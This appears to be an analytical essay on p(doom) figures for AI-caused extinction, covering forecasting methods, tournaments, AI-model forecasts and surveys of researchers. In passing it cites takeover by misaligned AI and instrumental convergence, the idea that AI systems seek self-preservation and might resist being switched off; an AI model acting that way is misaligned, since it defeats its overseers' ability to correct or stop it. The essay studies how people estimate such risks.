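The deadline is the part of an estimate most easily lost. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade ending in 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly but writes, a few lines later, that he expects a greater than 10 per cent chance of destruction by 2030. Five days after that, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether to bother with a pension, and put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90 per cent. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4 per cent, and less if the danger grows as AI improves. The opposite mistake is also possible, since even some sceptics think there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000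 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

### Nothing to count

A speaker can fix these problems by naming the event, the deadline and the conditions, but that doesn't answer an objection raised in July 2024 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody has a method for turning even a well-defined question about AI and extinction into a probability that a sceptic should accept. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of such forecasts, but not to researchers making them as an academic exercise or companies using them privately. Their reasoning is that a government owes its citizens a justification for such restrictions, and a guess expressed as a precise number doesn't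 provide one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to point to past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but they see no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. Writers have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

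Theory can sometimes provide an estimate when there are no past cases to count, as it does for asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas with AI the unknowns are what engineers will invent and how governments will respond.

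The remaining support for these numbers is the forecaster's record, which Scott Alexander relied on when he defended probabilities for one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor think a record built on elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, just as nobody would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1 per cent. That forecaster badly exaggerates rare dangers, but only about one question in a hundred is rare enough for it to matter. If the floor is ε, the expected gap in their logarithmic scores (which reward a forecaster for giving a high probability to whatever then happens) is about ε². Luck moves individual scores by far more, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴, or about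 a hundred million for a floor of 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. So people can catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare events by asking about enough of them, but they can't test forecasts of human extinction this way because they can't collect 1,000 settled questions about it.

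It is also unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in the safety community a high p(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity". Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who says zero and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty. But a member of Samotsvety, the prize-winning forecasting team, has pointed to a bias in the other direction. If a great pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says zero every year for ten years has an 82 per cent chance of being right every time, and would then look better over that decade than one who correctly says 2 per cent.

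### Replies to the sceptics

The reply on Liron Shapira's podcast came within about a week. The notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". The charge would be fair if they denied that one-off events can have probabilities, but they say they largely agree with Alexander that such events can. They object that little evidence supports these particular numbers.

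A better reply is to look for evidence. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) had already collected past cases that might resemble the arrival of AGI and worked out the starting probability each would suggest. The estimates for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases counted and how. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. The range for extinction is too wide to settle whether 0.1 or 10 per cent is the better estimate, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the past won't produce a usable figure. But the range doesn't support Marc Andreessen's zero, and most of the cases don't support a probability above 50 per cent, so Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95 per cent has to rest on arguments about AI in particular.

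Models have the same problem. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk gave him a figure above 10 per cent, while reviewers who used the same model got different figures. It also reports that Ben Garfinkel estimates the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4 per cent and still thinks major efforts to reduce it are justified. People can use a model like Carlsmith's, as they can Yoshua Bengio's breakdown, to find which step they disagree about, but not to determine who is right about it.

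Englander, a reader of the essay, asked whether uncertainty about the risk doesn't weaken the case against restrictions on AI development as well as the case for them. The essay tells governments to reject such restrictions and says they would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the danger were negligible, and Englander thought governments should also check that their policies would do good if the danger were high. The essay defends its position by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a legislature, but it gives no guidance on how worried to be. OpenAI's employees weren't asking the state to do anything when they passed round Emmett Shear's figure, and neither is a researcher deciding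 which problem to work on.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who also answered the essay, argued that people who give numbers have to show how their beliefs fit together. A sceptic might put extinction by AI at one in a million, and a worrier at 10 per cent. If an AI-assisted cyberattack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic, who had given that a 1 per cent chance, might move to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80 per cent chance, might move only to 10.2 per cent.

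The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1 per cent chance, and would put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand after it, must already put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 or more (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001). That is at least ten times the stated figure. This error is the best evidence for the product manager's case, since nobody would have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and then "a bit more worried". Consistent estimates can still be wrong, but inconsistency is one of the few faults in a p(doom) that anyone can detect before the event.

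Yudkowsky, whose figure is the most notorious, stated the sceptics' rule most briefly. In 2008 he advised against using a procedure with no numbers in it to produce something that looks like a probability, and wrote that numbers should come from numbers. This fits his later refusal to express his intuitions as log-odds. Taken strictly, the rule rules out nearly every p(doom) on record, including breakdowns that multiply guesses correctly. It also rules out a good deal of successful forecasting. On 15 December 2021, when Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, about 100 people on Metaculus together gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade before 2023. By 11 February they had reached 70 per cent, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and the invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters were weighing news without a formula, and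 their deadline was close enough for everyone to find out how well they had done.

### Forecasting what people can still change

According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen worries that people in the AI industry treat the probability of doom as something their own choices cannot change.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the difficulty with an asteroid. Suppose astronomers find a large one heading for Earth and engineers are certain to deflect it. The chance of extinction is then close to zero, but it would be a disastrous mistake to infer that nobody needs to deflect it. For asteroids, the solution is to calculate the risk as if people did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making them sell. The reader concluded that probabilities were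 useless for AI risk.

That goes too far, because a forecaster can compare two courses of action without knowing what "doing nothing" would mean. Yudkowsky's preferred question, about the chance of doom given some policy, allows this kind of comparison. But the answer can mislead, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an election to explain why. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win, a bad economy will tend to follow Democratic victories even if the Democrats are blameless. In the same way, governments might sign a treaty on AI only after something frightening had happened. The chance of doom given a treaty could then be high even if the treaty reduced the danger. Anyone deciding whether to support the treaty needs to know what it would change, which is harder to estimate than the chance of doom with a treaty or the chance without one.

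On LessWrong, people who dislike the fatalism of p(doom) have been asked whether they think they can personally shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent. One user put the difference between his own best and worst choices at less than 0.01 percentage points, so for him a p(doom) is much like a weather forecast. Another replied that many people think the odds would be substantially lower given international action. Both are right, so whether the objection holds depends on who is giving the estimate. A guest at a house party can reasonably forecast the end of the world as an onlooker, but when Dario Amodei gives his p(doom), he is partly forecasting the conduct of Anthropic, which he runs.

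### What careful forecasters say

The most thorough attempts to get better numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose head, Josh Rosenberg, declined to give a figure at Grace's table. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its report appeared in July 2023. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The 169 participants answered questions with stated deadlines, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another. Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what the others would say.

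The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, for extinction by AI, the median AI expert gave 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Ambiguity about "doom" can't explain the spread, because the participants had months to study the same question and each other's arguments. Few of them changed their minds. One participant complained afterwards that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning, and that the tournament wasn't designed for going into detail.

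Shendruk says that combining such answers only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging does help when people's errors differ, because they partly cancel, as they did in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on Ukraine. But it can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nobody knows how much of the error on this subject is shared. The choice of forecasters also seems to matter a great deal. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 Samotsvety forecasters had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, provided no other AI catastrophe came first. The superforecasters put extinction at 0.38 per cent. A takeover is a broader event than extinction, but it would have to be about 65 times as likely to reconcile the two figures. Both groups have outstanding records, so we can't use those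 records to tell which estimate is better.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which covered extinction but also a severe fall in population or in people's reported well-being. The median estimate was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works, which facts about AI were unlikely to change.

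In its more recent work, the Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, and gives them scenarios so that their answers don't depend on private guesses about how fast AI will improve. In the May and June 2026 survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the slow scenario had AI serving as a capable assistant by 2030, and the rapid one had it matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

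In September 2026 the institute added forecasts by AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median answer of four leading models, each of which searches the web and writes a short justification. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the first results, which appear below beside the human experts' answers. The AI systems answered a nearly identical question, with a threshold of at least a tenth.

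| Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the AI models give higher probabilities of catastrophe than the human experts do, even when the experts assume rapid progress. The models' forecasts range from 1.5 per cent for Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Harford, writing a little later, gives the AIRO figure for 2050 as less than 5 per cent. The institute reruns the forecasts every week, which probably explains the difference and is also a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

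The AI forecasts aren't an independent second opinion. All four models come from Anthropic or OpenAI and learned from text that people wrote, and a model that searches the web for evidence on AI catastrophe is likely to find the same estimates it might be expected to check. The models are appealing because people can ask them the same question, in the same words, as often as they like.

None of these medians supports a p(doom) like Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's. The median human expert in the table puts the chance that AI kills at least 800 million people by 2050 at one in fifty. No one would accept that risk in a new medicine, but it is well below every figure in the conversation at Nicole Levin's San Francisco party.

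### What a good score would prove

The case for trusting any of these forecasters rests on their record on questions whose answers can be checked. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but he reports two weaknesses that matter for p(doom). In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters on these. Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did so in September.

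In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if anyone's estimates of extinction risk deserve weight, it is those of forecasting specialists rather than AI experts. Since then, AI experts have been more accurate than forecasting specialists, at least about the speed of AI progress.

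The low estimates of extinction are not necessarily wrong for the same reason. The institute's scenarios give a rough idea of how much the pace of progress affects them. The median expert's figure for 2050 is 2 per cent with no scenario specified and 5 per cent under rapid progress. Planners should care about an increase that large in relative terms, but 5 per cent is still far below 50. Most of the gap between the experts and the people with the highest figures must come from different views of what a very capable AI would do, and being right about the pace of progress doesn't show that someone is right about that.

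Smaller disasters may also help people check the forecasts. AIRO forecasts losses well below a tenth of humanity too, and Harford suggests that people may learn something about the larger disasters from these smaller ones, which they can observe. The institute's human panel considered an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. If it does happen, the experts and superforecasters think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, so some of them will still be alive when their forecasts can be checked.

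Estimates of narrower dangers can also give decision-makers something definite to act on. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Researchers can test whether a model has that ability, but they have no comparable test for "doom".

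This applies the asteroid method to AI by using small disasters to estimate the risk of large ones, but the method is weaker here. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with a chatbot may have little in common with a superintelligence that disobeys everyone. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal doubts that counting deaths from AI would help at all, because there are too few for a good trend, any trend would probably yield a tiny chance of extinction, and it would describe today's systems when the worry is about future ones. Forecasters who do well on the 50-death question will have shown that they understand AI accidents, but not necessarily that they can estimate the risk of extinction.

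Fixed questions are still useful even if the forecasts are wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, compares them to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. If the same sort of people answer the same question every year, a change in their answers shows how informed opinion has changed. A list that puts Hinton's figure from one year beside Fridman's from another can't show this.

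The institute has also searched for early signs that would bring the two sides together. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 short-range questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about the long-range risk. In the earlier study of the two groups of 11, even one of the most informative questions that will be answered by 2030 was likely to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, leaving the concerned and the sceptical about 19 percentage points apart.

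## Whether the answers spread and change like articles of faith

If p(doom) figures work like articles of faith, people in the group should give similar figures, rarely change them, and punish anyone who gives a very different one. A person's figure should also depend more on the people they associate with than on the arguments they have heard. There is evidence on all four predictions, though the evidence about punishing dissent is little more than a handful of remarks.

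### How closely members agree

Published figures for P(doom) range from under 0.01 per cent, given by Yann LeCun, to at least 99.9 per cent, given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Yampolskiy's odds of doom are about ten million times LeCun's. This gap isn't good evidence against a creed, because LeCun is a critic of the people who worry about AI, and his disagreement with them doesn't show that they disagree with each other. The fair test is whether people who take part in the circle agree. Membership has to be defined by something other than giving a high figure, or the members would agree by definition.

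Several people on Grey and Segerie's list of 11 estimates have worked on AI safety for years. Yampolskiy has the highest figure, followed by Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95 per cent, Dan Hendrycks at above 80, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at 50, and Paul Christiano at 46. But such lists aren't random samples, because they leave out anyone who declines to give a number in public, as Neel Nanda did. The figures also measure different things. Christiano's 46 includes permanent dystopias. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 about the chance of an AI takeover if very powerful AI arrived soon, and said that he had little sympathy for anyone who put it below 10 per cent or above 90. The 50 appears to be someone's midpoint of that range.

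In February 2026, organisers asked people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let them publish their answers gave probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent.

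Whether that is close agreement depends on how the range is measured. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The summit's range is three times as wide in percentage points but much narrower in odds, since the upper end is about 6 times the lower end at the summit and about 54 times in the tournament. The leaders at the summit agree that the risk is not tiny but otherwise disagree a good deal. This limited agreement is unsurprising, because few people build a career around a danger they consider negligible.

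They also don't treat the classic doomer story, the takeover by misaligned AI that Yudkowsky made famous, as settled doctrine. When the organisers asked whether the field should spend more or less on various dangers, the 59 respondents leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on that one. Of the 59, 43 wanted to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

### Changes of mind

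Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published one of the fullest records of a p(doom) changing. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), Robins worked through 11 claims that Liron Shapira calls the Doom Train. Anyone who rejects doom has to accept at least one of them, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity. Robins gave each claim a probability, and together these implied a 30.63 per cent chance of doom.

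He thought that was too high, so he multiplied it by three discounts. Earlier predictions of doom had failed (0.75), superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine (0.2), and AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed (0.6). The result was 2.76 per cent. Over the next 14 months he changed both the estimate and the discounts.

| Date | From the 11 claims | After allowing for other people's views |
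|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | 3.38% |
| July 2025, after a debate with Shapira | 37.5% | 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.22% | 17.42% |

Robins, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), says that new evidence raised his estimate modestly and that most of the increase came from changing his method. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the median superforecaster's figure of 0.88 per cent and 40 per cent to his own figure of 42.22 per cent.

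His arithmetic supports his account. If he had kept the original discounts and changed only his answers on the 11 claims, his estimate would have risen from 3.38 to 3.8 per cent. If he had changed only the method, it would have reached about 15.5 per cent. New evidence about the claims therefore explains between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the 14-point rise. But he also had evidence for changing the method. He had been reassured by the silence of people inside the AI companies, and by 2026 more than 1,300 of their employees had signed a statement calling for the government to help slow AI development. He trusted superforecasters less because they had given a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July.

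The final number still depends heavily on choices that Robins calls largely arbitrary. If he had given the superforecasters the 80 per cent weight he says he gave them the year before, he would have reached about 9 per cent. If he had kept the 60 per cent weight but averaged the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, he would have reached about 5 per cent. He also misapplied his original discounts. He called them Bayes factors, which multiply the odds, but he multiplied the probability by them. Applied properly, they would have given 3.8 per cent in the first post instead of 2.76 per cent.

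Parts of this record could support the view that p(doom) is a creed. Before Robins did any calculations, he believed the answer was between 1 and 5 per cent, and his first result fell in the middle of that range. He warned readers that this was a red flag for confirmation bias, and a commenter guessed that he might have picked different discounts if the 11 claims had given a different total. He was also moving into AI policy, and his estimate moved towards those of people already working on AI risk. But he didn't treat every event as confirmation. He raised the chance that people would catch and stop a dangerous AI from 20 to 30 per cent, because a series of alarming but limited incidents had made companies and governments pay attention.

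The 8 per cent in the table comes from Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an episode of *Doom Debates*. Robins had discounted his estimate because people with inside information weren't raising the alarm. Shapira read him a quote from a former director at the White House National Security Council praising Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Robins reduced the discount. He had changed his mind about who was worried, and ignoring that would have been inconsistent. Shapira said Robins was probably the first guest in the podcast's first year to announce a significant change to a probability. If so, the other guests, including the sceptics, fit the prediction of stubbornness fairly well.

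The political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, changed his answer in February 2026 in a way that is harder to interpret. At the start of Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, he put the chance of human extinction from any cause within 100 years below 1 per cent. An hour later Shapira asked for the chance of AI doom within 20 years, and Destiny raised his figure to 5 per cent. He may have been answering a broader question the second time, because Shapira had defined doom loosely, and at the start Destiny had also said that the chance of a disaster that kills most people but not everyone was probably less than 5 per cent. If he meant extinction both times, his estimate rose at least fivefold, since the second question allowed less time. He said a destructive hacking attack or physical attack by an AI would probably add 20 or 30 points almost at once.

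Hendrycks made a much larger change, from about 20 per cent to above 80 in the two years to 2023. Yoshua Bengio has become more hopeful, though he hasn't given a new number. Nobody has counted how many people in the circle never change their figures, and those who do change them are more likely to write about it.

### What dissent costs

There is little testimony that anyone has suffered for giving a low P(doom). Isaac King remembered a tweet about people being turned away from the cuddle pile, but it was probably a joke. Nicole Levin felt she had to give a number at her party, but nobody minded what the number was.

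Shapira comes closest to pressing people to give a number in a particular range. He calls 10 to 90 per cent "the sane zone", and stretched it to include Robins at 8. He told Destiny that 5 per cent was its lower edge and that 2 per cent would be an insane bet, because it means odds of 49 to 1 against doom. Destiny said he was glad to be inside. The remarks were good-humoured and neither guest depended on Shapira for anything. But he was still praising them for reaching an acceptable figure, and a newcomer with more at stake might have found the remarks harder to ignore.

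Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who vote posts up or down, have received low estimates well. A copy of Robins's first post, which gave 2.76 per cent, shows a score of 55, and a copy of the one that gave 17.42 per cent shows 26. The second may have scored lower because it was a follow-up, but readers didn't mark the first down for its low figure. One who disagreed with some of his claims voted for the post because it was easy to argue with. Another user described William MacAskill's 10 to 20 per cent as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles", and readers voted that post down at first. One explained that the phrase implied that people with lower figures weren't serious, and the writer agreed that the line was sloppy.

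A group can also avoid dissent by not inviting dissenters. When the organisers of the February summit published their results, one critic complained that they had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, given them memos by admired insiders, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one outlook, but thought that many had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter, who wanted the summit to include the fiercest critics from each part of the field, guessed that it had done neither very well nor very badly at this.

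Giving a high figure can also cause trouble. Emmett Shear's 50 per cent alarmed OpenAI employees, and Robins suspects that some officials keep quiet about extinction for fear of harming their careers. None of these people reports losing a job, a grant or a friend over a p(doom). But anyone who left the circle for that reason might not write about it on the circle's own forums, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that people can dissent without penalty.

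### Researchers who never joined

Katja Grace, who hosted the dinner in West Berkeley, also led what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15 per cent took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The team released the results in January 2024, and a journal published them in October 2025.

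Every respondent saw a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The team also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction, to test how much the wording mattered.

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
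| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The means were 9 per cent for the question about long-run effects, 16.2 per cent for the general question about extinction and 14.4 per cent for the version with a 100-year limit.

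Extinction through losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. An article of faith ought to be less sensitive to wording than these estimates were.

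Most of these researchers had little to do with the p(doom) circle. Only about a tenth had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. More than half of the 671 researchers who answered another question said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The researchers' answers were hardly a creed, but a figure from someone who has barely thought about the question isn't a considered estimate either. AI Impacts itself warns that people unused to probabilities may say 5 per cent when they mean a far smaller chance.

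The survey's critics think it prompted these answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the doomers' point of view. If many researchers like him stayed away, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Few people therefore quit partway through, but some of the 85 per cent who never took part may have stayed away because they recognised the organisers.

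Publicity does not seem to have spread the belief among AI researchers, though the test is rough. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT appeared and two open letters brought fears about AI to a wide public. Researchers' median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The second survey covered more venues, though researchers from the original two had similar views to the rest.

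AI Impacts ran the same survey again in 2024, but the results were slow to arrive. When AlexChalk, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), asked other forum users for newer figures, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. A different team surveyed about 50 per cent more researchers in 2025, but only 4 per cent of those it contacted replied. The most recent evidence on experts' reasoning comes from the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. Its optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Robins had become more hopeful on much the same point, and people can disagree about it without belonging to a group.

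### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked whether people who dismiss the danger know the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

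Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others as a potential agent that might resist. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.27, industry professionals 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers' average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. The scores are therefore weak evidence that membership has a strong effect on opinion. Despite the two clusters, 77 per cent of all respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

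Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. This assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern, but lack of concern could also cause the ignorance, because people who find a subject silly don't study its vocabulary. One of the four ideas, coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. Someone who knows it well has probably read Yudkowsky or people who admire him, so the quiz partly measures group membership. The concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame their concern on ignorance.

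People at a Harvard event changed their answers after hearing the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, compares the anonymous answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after. They answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment from Grace's survey, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

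The median answer was already around 50 per cent before Soares spoke, ten times the median among Grace's researchers, and around 70 afterwards. That increase looks larger than it was, because people chose among seven broad ranges and the median moved from one to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 kept their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
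|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support a conclusion. The answers from before the talk are more useful, because people who knew little about the subject started with about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. In this audience, long exposure to the arguments hadn't produced higher figures. But everyone had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the newcomers were probably more worried than most. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously.

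### Learning, joining or fitting in

Three processes could explain why people close to AI safety tend to give higher figures. They may have learned the arguments and found them convincing. They may have already been worried and sought out others who were (self-selection). Or they may have adopted the views of the people around them (socialisation). The creed framing relies on socialisation, but all three processes would produce most of what these studies found.

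Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey had 44 respondents. One commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* had correctly predicted that staff at MIRI would give much higher estimates than everyone else. A person's employer was therefore a good guide to their p(doom). This could be because MIRI's staff had spent years on the arguments, because the institute mostly attracts people who already fear AI catastrophe, or because its staff work together every day. The evidence from the newcomers at Harvard is just as ambiguous, since people who have heard few arguments should change their estimates most on hearing good ones, but people new to a group may also be the most eager to agree with it.

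A lottery could separate self-selection from the other two. Fellowships in AI safety often have more good applicants than places. Suppose a fellowship draws lots among 200 suitable applicants for 100 places. When they apply, their average p(doom) is 20 per cent, against 9 per cent for AI researchers in general. A year later the average is 35 per cent among the fellows and 25 per cent among the applicants who lost the draw. The initial gap of 11 points is due to self-selection. Of the 15 points by which the fellows' average then rose, 5 came from the news or their own reading, since the applicants who lost the draw rose by that much too, and the other 10 came from the fellowship.

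Those 10 points could still come from learning or socialisation. To find out which, the organisers could have some fellows read the best case for each side alone, and have others spend time with the group without being given the arguments. Field ran a related experiment, giving each respondent one of four readings at random and asking for their views before and after. One reading, included for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. With fewer than 30 people per reading, only a fairly large effect would show up clearly. The experiment also didn't test socialisation, because respondents had no group to fit in with.

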